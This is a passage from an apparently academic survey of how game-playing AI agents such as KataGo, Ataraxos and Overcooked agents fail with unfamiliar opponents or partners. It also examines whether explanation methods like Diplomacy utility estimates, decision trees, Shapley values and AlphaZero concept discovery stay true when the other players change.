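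KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, well under 1%, from positions typical of the attack. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training the program to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the network design was at fault. The researchers then trained adversaries against each defended program. The table gives the results when the program searched 65,536 positions per move.

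| Defence | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| Training from attack positions (version of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

Programs trained against a fixed attack soon beat it almost every time, and successful new attacks generally took more computing power. One adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when the program searched 4,096. However, no defence withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks varied the old one in ways that hardly matter to a human defender, which shows that the programs had learned to handle particular examples without learning what they had in common.

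Since changing the network design did not help, Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause. An equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may give the learner little incentive to explore positions they both misjudge, so training would cover those positions poorly. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

### Measurements in poker and Stratego

In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact exploitability for games more than 10,000 times as large as Leduc poker, but relies on head-to-head matches for still larger games. Even small games can be hard for a learning algorithm. In *BluffJAX* (2026), a neural-network version of CFR came close to equilibrium in Kuhn poker after 100 iterations but struggled in Leduc.

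*NashDreamer* (2026) estimates exploitability in Battleship and the card game Goofspiel by training exploiters on a fixed budget. In one case, on two of ten training runs, the exploiters did worse on average than the strategies they replaced. A true best response cannot do worse, so the budget was too small. An exploiter can also fall well short of a best response without doing worse than the strategy it replaced, which is harder to detect.

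More computation during play does not always lower exploitability. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) compares several search methods in small games. One method seemed to make the strongest starting strategies in Goofspiel and Leduc slightly more exploitable, even with extra training time.

Stratego is far too large for an exact calculation, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible configurations. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which beat the game's most decorated human player, Pim Niemeijer, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had 20 games over three weeks to look for weaknesses.

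This is better evidence than a few games against unsuspecting people. An earlier program, DeepNash, won 42 of 50 online games against players who did not know they were playing a fixed program, but at the 2023 world championship it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it. Niemeijer's defeat still does not put an upper limit on Ataraxos's exploitability, because his strategy is only one possible $\hat y$. DORA also beat top players who had practised against it, and then lost nine games in ten to a trained exploiter.

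Another of Sokota and colleagues' experiments shows how a program can come to depend on its own model of the opponent. Ataraxos compares its possible moves by simulating a limited number of further moves after each one, with its own network playing both sides, and averaging the network's estimates of the positions reached. A penalty keeps the chosen move close to what the network would have played without search. This search raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2095 to 2218. Without the penalty, search lowered the rating to 1733. The researchers explain that the search had overfitted to quirks of the network that other opponents do not share.

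### What a minimax explanation needs

The claim "it plays soundly against anyone" may be true of an equilibrium strategy but false of the network that approximates it. It is false of DORA and KataGo, as the exploiters' win rates show. Those win rates give a large lower bound on $\varepsilon$, which is enough to refute the claim.

To explain a policy's behavior by citing the minimax theorem, researchers need to measure its exploitability, $\varepsilon$, and they need an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ to guarantee a payoff of at least $v - \varepsilon$. They can calculate $\varepsilon$ exactly in small games. But Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody can calculate a policy's exploitability exactly in a game of that size. Researchers can then report only how far particular exploiters lowered the agent's payoff and how much training those exploiters had.

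Like the payoff floor, the explanation "it mixes so as not to be exploited" may fail for a trained network. It gives the reason for an equilibrium mixture, but a mixture that is easy to exploit does not serve that purpose. The network may still have learned its mixture because training pushed it roughly toward being harder to exploit, but that is a claim about training and does not guarantee how the network will fare against a new opponent.

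### Overcooked with people

Poor coverage also causes failures in cooperative games, where these failures are easy to mistake for a clash of conventions. Carroll and colleagues trained agents in five Overcooked kitchens. For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between people, split the data in two, and trained one network on each half to imitate the players. One network served as a training partner for some of the agents, and the other stood in for a human in the tests.

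Self-play agents scored very well with themselves but far worse with the stand-in human. They struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. Agents trained with the other imitator did much better. The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent. The agents trained with an imitator did better than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people can learn to work around an agent's habits.

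Some of these habits look like conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents acted as if everyone would move in one direction for a given task, and kept colliding with people who went the other way. Either direction works if both cooks follow it. Other failures look more like inexperience. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only one, and waited for their human partner to serve soup from it while the partner was filling the other.

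Carroll and colleagues recognised that training with an imitator might help simply because it acts more randomly than a self-play partner and so exposes the agent to more situations, whether or not the imitator resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because agents trained in a varied population should also have been robust, and planning agents can work out what to do from any position, yet both did badly with the stand-in human. Still, they accepted that training on a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

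### Separating coverage from conventions

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the coverage explanation directly in *OvercookedV2*. They first built a small example, the Button Game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb for Bob. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always identify the animal without prior agreement with Alice. He cannot do this in the Cat and Dog game.

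Ten pairs trained by self-play still failed when the researchers swapped partners between pairs. Each Bob had learned how to respond only to the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with all ten Alices.

For Overcooked itself, Gessler and colleagues had separately trained agents play together and saved every tenth position from those games. Each agent then trained by self-play as before, but started its games from positions drawn at random from this collection. The researchers repeated this ten times during training. The agents practised in situations that unfamiliar partners create. They never trained with those partners, which was meant to stop them from developing shared conventions. All the agents drew on the same collection, though, which could have made their habits somewhat more alike.

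| Kitchen | Self-play, standard | Cross-play, standard | Self-play, wider coverage | Cross-play, wider coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, wider coverage removed nearly all of the loss. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it more than doubled the cross-play score, and no pairing failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage, rather than incompatible conventions, causes most of the failures in Overcooked. That is a fair reading of the table as a whole, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remain in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. They think Coordination Ring probably has two equally good strategies, which fits the collisions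 Carroll and colleagues saw. Part of its remaining gap may therefore be structural.

These partners were also trained agents, not people. In Cramped Room, agents performed almost as well with partners from other training runs as with their own. But when Gessler and colleagues tried the agents released by Carroll and colleagues, they found that if a human left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion. The agents had already learned every step needed to make another soup. This looks like a coverage failure that cross-play between seeds did not detect.

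### New kitchens with hidden recipes

Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which coverage alone should not be enough. Both cooks can see everything in the original game, but in OvercookedV2 each sees only a limited area. Recipes vary at random, and the sign showing the current recipe may be visible to only one cook, who must find a way to tell the other what to make.

In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, a cook can give up some reward to press a button that shows its partner the recipe, much as Alice can remove the wall in Cat and Dog. The Test-Time Protocol kitchens have no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they could work out a code as they play. The Demo Cook kitchens have neither the button nor this feedback, so a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

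| Kitchen | Cross-play, standard | Self-play, wider coverage | Cross-play, wider coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | 165 | −16 |
| Test-Time Protocol Simple | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Test-Time Protocol Wide | −30 | 137 | −12 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 36 | 170 | 112 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 192 | 60 |

Scores can be negative because agents can lose points for mistakes such as delivering the wrong dish. Cross-play scores varied widely between pairings, so the small differences mean little. Wider coverage helped a lot in Demo Cook Simple, where an ingredient in the pot is informative whoever put it there. In the other kitchens, most of the gap remained. Recordings showed self-play agents using arbitrary signals, such as an ingredient placed on the middle counter, which unfamiliar partners did not understand. Other-play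 raised cross-play scores in most kitchens, but they stayed far below its self-play scores.

This suggests a test for any agent that fails with new co-players. Researchers can retrain it on a much wider range of situations, without letting it train with those co-players or learn their conventions. If the retrained agent succeeds with them, the dependence was not structural, so the original failure is not evidence that the game forces players to rely on shared conventions. The original agent still has its weakness, because retraining produces a different policy.

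If the new agent still fails, the result is ambiguous, because the extra training may have missed the situations that mattered. Training on attack positions did not remove KataGo's weakness, for example, yet that weakness cannot be structural, because the structure of Go ensures that some strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. To attribute a failure to a game's structure, researchers also need evidence of incompatible conventions. For instance, one agent might leave an ingredient on the counter as a signal that its new partner does not understand.

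## What explanation methods assume about the other players

Someone who sees only the cook with the ingredient can't tell that it is a signal, because that depends on how a partner responds. Most methods for explaining multi-agent policies therefore simulate other players, predict them or use records of games with them, so the resulting explanation may be true only of those players.

### Utilities, forecasts and correlations

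Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, propose three kinds of explanation for games in which players both cooperate and compete. Their main example is no-press Diplomacy. Suppose a user wants to know why Austria should give a particular set of orders. One method estimates how good those orders are for every player. It simulates the next turn many times, with Austria's orders fixed and everyone else's drawn from their policies, and averages the results. For player $j$, this estimates

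$$\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[R_j + \gamma V_j(s')\big],$$

where $a_{-i}$ are the other players' actions, $R_j$ is player $j$'s reward on that turn, $s'$ is the resulting position, $V_j$ is an estimate of player $j$'s later rewards, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. In one position, Austria helps Turkey keep Italy out of Constantinople and also attacks Venice. The estimates present these orders as friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy.

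The other players enter this formula twice. Their policies $\pi_{-i}$ determine what they do next turn, and $V_j$ depends on the policies everyone is assumed to follow for the rest of the game. A user who replaced $\pi_{-i}$ but kept the old $V_j$ would change the other players' policies for the next turn but still assume the old ones for every turn after that.

Another method lists the orders each other player gives most often in the simulations. Diplomacy players reveal their orders simultaneously, so the simulation draws the others' orders independently of Austria's. This one-turn forecast is therefore the same whichever orders Austria is considering, and is a claim about the other players' behaviour rather than Austria's policy.

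The remaining method measures how closely two players' interests align. It simulates many turns in which every player follows their own policy and calculates the correlation between the two players' utilities. Orner and colleagues interpret a strongly positive correlation as a sign of cooperation and a strongly negative one as a sign of conflict.

In some games, the payoffs alone determine this correlation. It is −1 in a two-player zero-sum game and 1 in a common-payoff game, whatever the policies, provided that the outcomes vary and the value estimates are accurate. In other games it depends on how people play. In the concert game, both players want to meet but each prefers a different concert. If each independently insists on its favourite with probability 2/3, the correlation is 2/3, because their payoffs depend mostly on whether they meet. If they instead flip a shared coin to choose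 the concert, they always meet, and one gets 2 whenever the other gets 1. The correlation is then −1, as in a zero-sum game, even though the players' preferences haven't changed.

Diplomacy's fixed total also affects how to interpret correlations between players' utilities. If seven players' utilities add up to a constant and have equal variance, their pairwise correlations must average −1/6, so a pair with a correlation of zero is more aligned than average.

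### Agreement with human players

Orner and colleagues compared the correlations with human judgement. A strong Diplomacy player and an intermediate one each studied 30 positions and named up to two friends and two enemies of a given country. The researchers then scored several rankings of the other countries by how well each matched these choices, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Whose choices | Random ranking | Ranking by supply centres | Ranking by correlation | Other person's ranking |
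|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player's enemies | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85–0.87 |
| Strong player's friends | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71–0.74 |
| Intermediate player's enemies | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.81–0.83 |
| Intermediate player's friends | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70–0.74 |

The correlations beat the random and supply-centre rankings every time. They matched the strong player's choices less well than the other person did, but matched the intermediate player's choices about as well or better.

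This test assumes that the simulated agents play like humans, and Orner and colleagues expect the scores to fall if they don't. The result is therefore evidence about the agents' policies as well as the method. It does not show who Austria's friends would be among six copies of DORA, which learned Diplomacy without any human games. The correlations might be quite different among those agents, and the annotators would have no way of knowing.

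In a separate study, 23 people who knew the rules of Diplomacy saw three positions, each with two possible sets of orders. They rated how willing they were to choose each set before and after seeing an explanation. When the explanation combined all three methods, 65% became more willing to choose the orders with the higher simulated utility, and 57% became less willing to choose the others. With the combined explanation, 41% also reported a better understanding of how their preferred orders affected friends and enemies, compared with 36% with utilities and correlations and 23% with forecasts alone. The result for forecasts alone was not statistically significant.

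This study used the same kind of simulation to produce the explanations and to determine which orders were better. It is good evidence that people follow the explanations, but it did not test whether the recommended orders would do better against other opponents.

### Replacing the con-artist

Orner and colleagues also designed a three-player game in which robbery suspects exchange private messages and then each declare the other two guilty or innocent. If everyone declares everyone innocent, each suspect gets five years in prison. If two clear each other and blame the third, and the third blames nobody, the first two go free and the third gets 20 years. GPT-4 played all the suspects, and prompts made one a con-artist, one a politician and one a trusting "simple-person".

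In a study with 33 computer science students, explanations moved 73% of answers towards the message with the higher simulated utility. GPT-4 chose the higher-rated message 91% of the time with an explanation and 47% without one. Explanations this influential could do harm if the user's real co-players differ from the simulated ones.

The researchers then replaced the con-artist with a second politician and recomputed the correlations. The original explanation had shown the politician and the simple-person cooperating against the con-artist, but the new one showed a mix of cooperation and competition among all three players.

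The suspects' declarations changed too. The politician blamed the simple-person five times in 40 games with the con-artist. In 40 games with two politicians, one blamed the simple-person 23 times and the other 16. The politicians had the same personality prompt in both sets of games, so the description "the politician protects the simple-person" depended largely on who else was playing. "The politician sides against manipulators" would be closer to the prompt, but the second set of games can't test that because it had no con-artist.

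A forecast can be wrong even when the players stay the same. Orner and colleagues generated forecasts by having GPT-4 always output its most likely next word. One forecast was that the con-artist would go free and the other two would get 20 years each. That outcome never occurred when GPT-4 generated words with some randomness, as in the researchers' other simulations.

### Decision trees that expect certain teammates

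Another approach replaces the neural network with a policy that people can read. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains decision trees to imitate a team of neural networks. Each branch of a tree tests one feature of what the agent observes, and each leaf gives an action. The trees have at most six levels. The agent then acts by following its tree, so a reader can see exactly what it will do after any observation, whoever the other players are.

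Why the tree has those branches is another matter. MAVIPER gives more weight to training situations in which the agent's own action matters. In a cooperative game, the weight for agent $i$ in situation $x$ is

$$w_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\Big[Q_i(x, a_i^*, a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_i, a_{-i})\Big],$$

where $a_i^*$ is the original network's action and $Q_i$ is an estimate of the payoff, learned with the original teammates. The method averages over the actions that the others might take. It also grows all the team's trees together, predicts how each finished tree will act, and discards situations in which too many trees would fail to copy their networks. Each tree is therefore fitted to the teammates that grow alongside it.

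Milani and colleagues tested the trees in a game with two defenders, two targets and an adversary that doesn't know which target is real. The defenders succeed by covering both targets. One defender's tree relied mostly on features of target 2, and the other's on features of target 1. When the researchers grew the trees independently, both relied mostly on features of the real target. The explanation "this defender goes to target 2 because its teammate covers target 1" depends on that teammate. A replacement from a team with the opposite arrangement might also go to target 2 and leave target 1 uncovered.

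Swapping trees between the ten runs would not test this properly, because the trees in every run imitated the same set of neural networks. The test would need several teams of networks, with each team trained separately.

The MAVIPER defenders played against five kinds of adversary and covered both targets in 76–79% of episodes. But the adversary reached the real target in 7% to 71% of episodes, depending on its kind. The claim that the defenders usually cover both targets was therefore true against all five, while the claim that they usually keep the adversary away from the real target was true against only some.

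### Credit for a team's result

When a team shares a reward, a user may want to know how much each agent contributed. One answer is the *Shapley value*, an idea from cooperative game theory. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in random order. An agent's credit is the average change in the payoff when it joins. With two agents, agent 1's credit is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big],$$

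where $v(S)$ is the payoff when only the agents in $S$ are present.

Many games can't run with players missing, so a researcher must decide what replaces them. For example, an agent might always play action *a* in the coordination game, where players score 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

| Agent's partner | Stand-in for an absent player | Agent's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Always plays a | Tosses a fair coin | 1/4 |
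| Always plays b | Tosses a fair coin | −1/4 |
| Always plays a | Always plays b | 0 |

In the first row, the payoff is 1/2 if one or both agents are missing and 1 if both are present, so $\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) = \tfrac{1}{4}$. The agent's policy is the same in all three rows, but the agent's credit changes with the partner and the choice of stand-in. A Shapley value therefore supports a claim about a particular team compared with particular stand-ins. Orner and colleagues add that this kind of credit poorly suits mixed-motive games, where the players usually have no collective payoff to divide.

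Boggess, Kraus and Feng work on summarizing what a team does and answering users' questions, such as when an agent takes an action or why it did not. An answer based on a team's past games can attribute an agent's action to something its partner happened to do, rather than to what the agent responds to. Suppose a cook goes to the pot whenever the soup is ready, and its training partner always picks up a plate just before then. The explanation "It goes to the pot when its partner has a plate" fits every game the pair has played, but is false with a partner that fetches plates late.

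### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for concepts that people might not know, then tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters.

When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation that it preferred with worse ones from the same search. They looked for a vector $w$, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

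$$w \cdot z_t^{+} \ge w \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at each step } t,$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations along the preferred and the worse continuation. The vector represents something that the better plan has more of. AlphaZero's own network guides the moves of both sides in the search, so the opponent in this explanation is AlphaZero itself.

To check that a candidate vector's concept could be taught, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared AlphaZero's games with human games and removed 27.1% of the rest because the concepts were not new enough.

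The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Their performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample was small and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for more counterintuitive moves.

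In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first. If Black attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3 anyway, but Black's king is now weaker. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White can later give up the queen and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.

Whether the queen sacrifice works with the pawn on h6 depends on the position, so that part of the explanation is the same whoever plays Black. But the claim that the bishop move leads to the sacrifice depends on who plays Black, because Black might not play h6.

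A concept like this can remain useful against any opponent because chess is a two-player zero-sum game. If AlphaZero's evaluation is accurate and a plan secures an advantage against the best replies, a player who continues correctly keeps at least that advantage against worse ones.

But AlphaZero may be wrong, as KataGo was about the positions that its adversary created. A person who knows the first move of a plan also has to find the later ones. And the soundest move may not be the most successful in practice, because a simple attack might win more often against someone who defends badly. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, points out that AlphaZero assumes optimal play, while people choose moves with fallible opponents in mind.

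The grandmasters solved puzzles instead of playing games, so the experiment doesn't show whether the concepts improved their results against people or other programs. The researchers also searched for the concepts in positions from AlphaZero's own games, and those positions may be rare in games between other players.

### When a label for a feature becomes false

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activations, although AlphaZero never saw a human game. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active when White's king is exposed and labels it accordingly. A new opponent may lead to positions where the feature is less accurate, but anyone can still check the label by looking at the board. A label about what another player intends is harder to apply to a new opponent.

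Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build such labels into the network. Their agents play tag in two teams, one defending a location and the other trying to reach it. A defender's network must first predict several concepts defined by an expert, including whether an opponent is within tagging range and which strategy the attacking team is using. It then uses these predictions to choose an action.

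The strategy concept can take the values "random", "left" and "right", which are the three strategies that the attackers used in training. The network outputs probabilities for these values that add up to 1, so it cannot indicate that none of them applies. If new attackers start on the left and then cross to the right, the network may assign a high probability to "left". An expert can normally fix a wrong concept by overwriting its value, but here none of the available values is correct. The concept "within range" doesn't have this problem, because its definition is the same for any attacker.

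The same thing can happen to a feature that a researcher finds and labels after training. Suppose a feature in an Overcooked agent is active when its partner stands by the pot with a plate. The training partner stands there only when it is about to serve, and it serves after 95 of every 100 activations, so the researcher labels the feature "partner is ready". A new partner often stands there idle with a plate, and serves after only 30 of every 100 activations.

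The frozen network still activates the feature after the same histories, and switching the feature on still makes the agent step aside if it did before. The label "partner is ready" is no longer accurate, though "partner is by the pot with a plate" still is.

The feature may still represent readiness, in which case the agent is now mistaken about its partner. Data from the training partner can't settle this, because the two descriptions nearly always apply together with that partner. Testing the feature with partners for which only one description applies would at least show which one it tracks.

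### Swapping the partner in Cat and Dog

Researchers can test whether an explanation depends on the partner by computing it with the training partner, recomputing it with several separately trained partners, and listing which statements remain true. The Cat and Dog game is small enough to do this by hand. In it, Alice can use a light to signal which animal it is, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game.

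Suppose Alice learned to turn on the light for a cat and leave it off for a dog, and her training partner learned the same code. Her policy is now frozen, and she has three new partners. Bill learned the opposite code. Carl ignores the light and takes the safe reward of 0.5 unless he can see the animal. Dan learned the same code as Alice, but never practised without the wall and guesses at random if she removes it. The table gives the expected payoff of each action when Alice sees a cat.

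| Alice's action | Training partner | Bill | Carl | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 10 | −10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Light off | −10 | 10 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Remove the wall | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| End the game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An explanation computed only with the training partner could include all of the following statements.

| Statement | Bill | Carl | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice turns on the light when she sees a cat | True | True | True |
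| The light gets her partner to guess "cat" | False | False | True |
| Turning on the light is her best choice | False | False | True |
| Removing the wall would earn 5 | True | True | False |
| Ending the game would earn 1 | True | True | True |

If Alice had been tested only with Dan, her signal would still have looked like a fact about the game. Dan fails without the wall because his practice didn't cover that case, so wider practice should fix the problem without changing his code.

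In larger games, a method that uses a value function, as Orner and colleagues' does, needs a new estimate of that function for each partner. The researcher should compare explanations at the same positions and over complete games, because a new partner may lead the agent into different positions. Small differences could be sampling error. Orner and colleagues repeated their estimates 50 times at each sample size to see how much they varied, and the same procedure would show how large a difference between partners must be to distinguish it from sampling error.

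Their experiment with the second politician comes close to this check, since they recomputed an explanation after replacing one player. But all the players were GPT-4 with different prompts, and they compared only the correlations. Milani and colleagues tested their trees with several opponents but measured performance, not whether explanations of the trees remained true. Neither paper recomputes an explanation with separately trained partners and reports which of its statements remain true, though other researchers may have done so.
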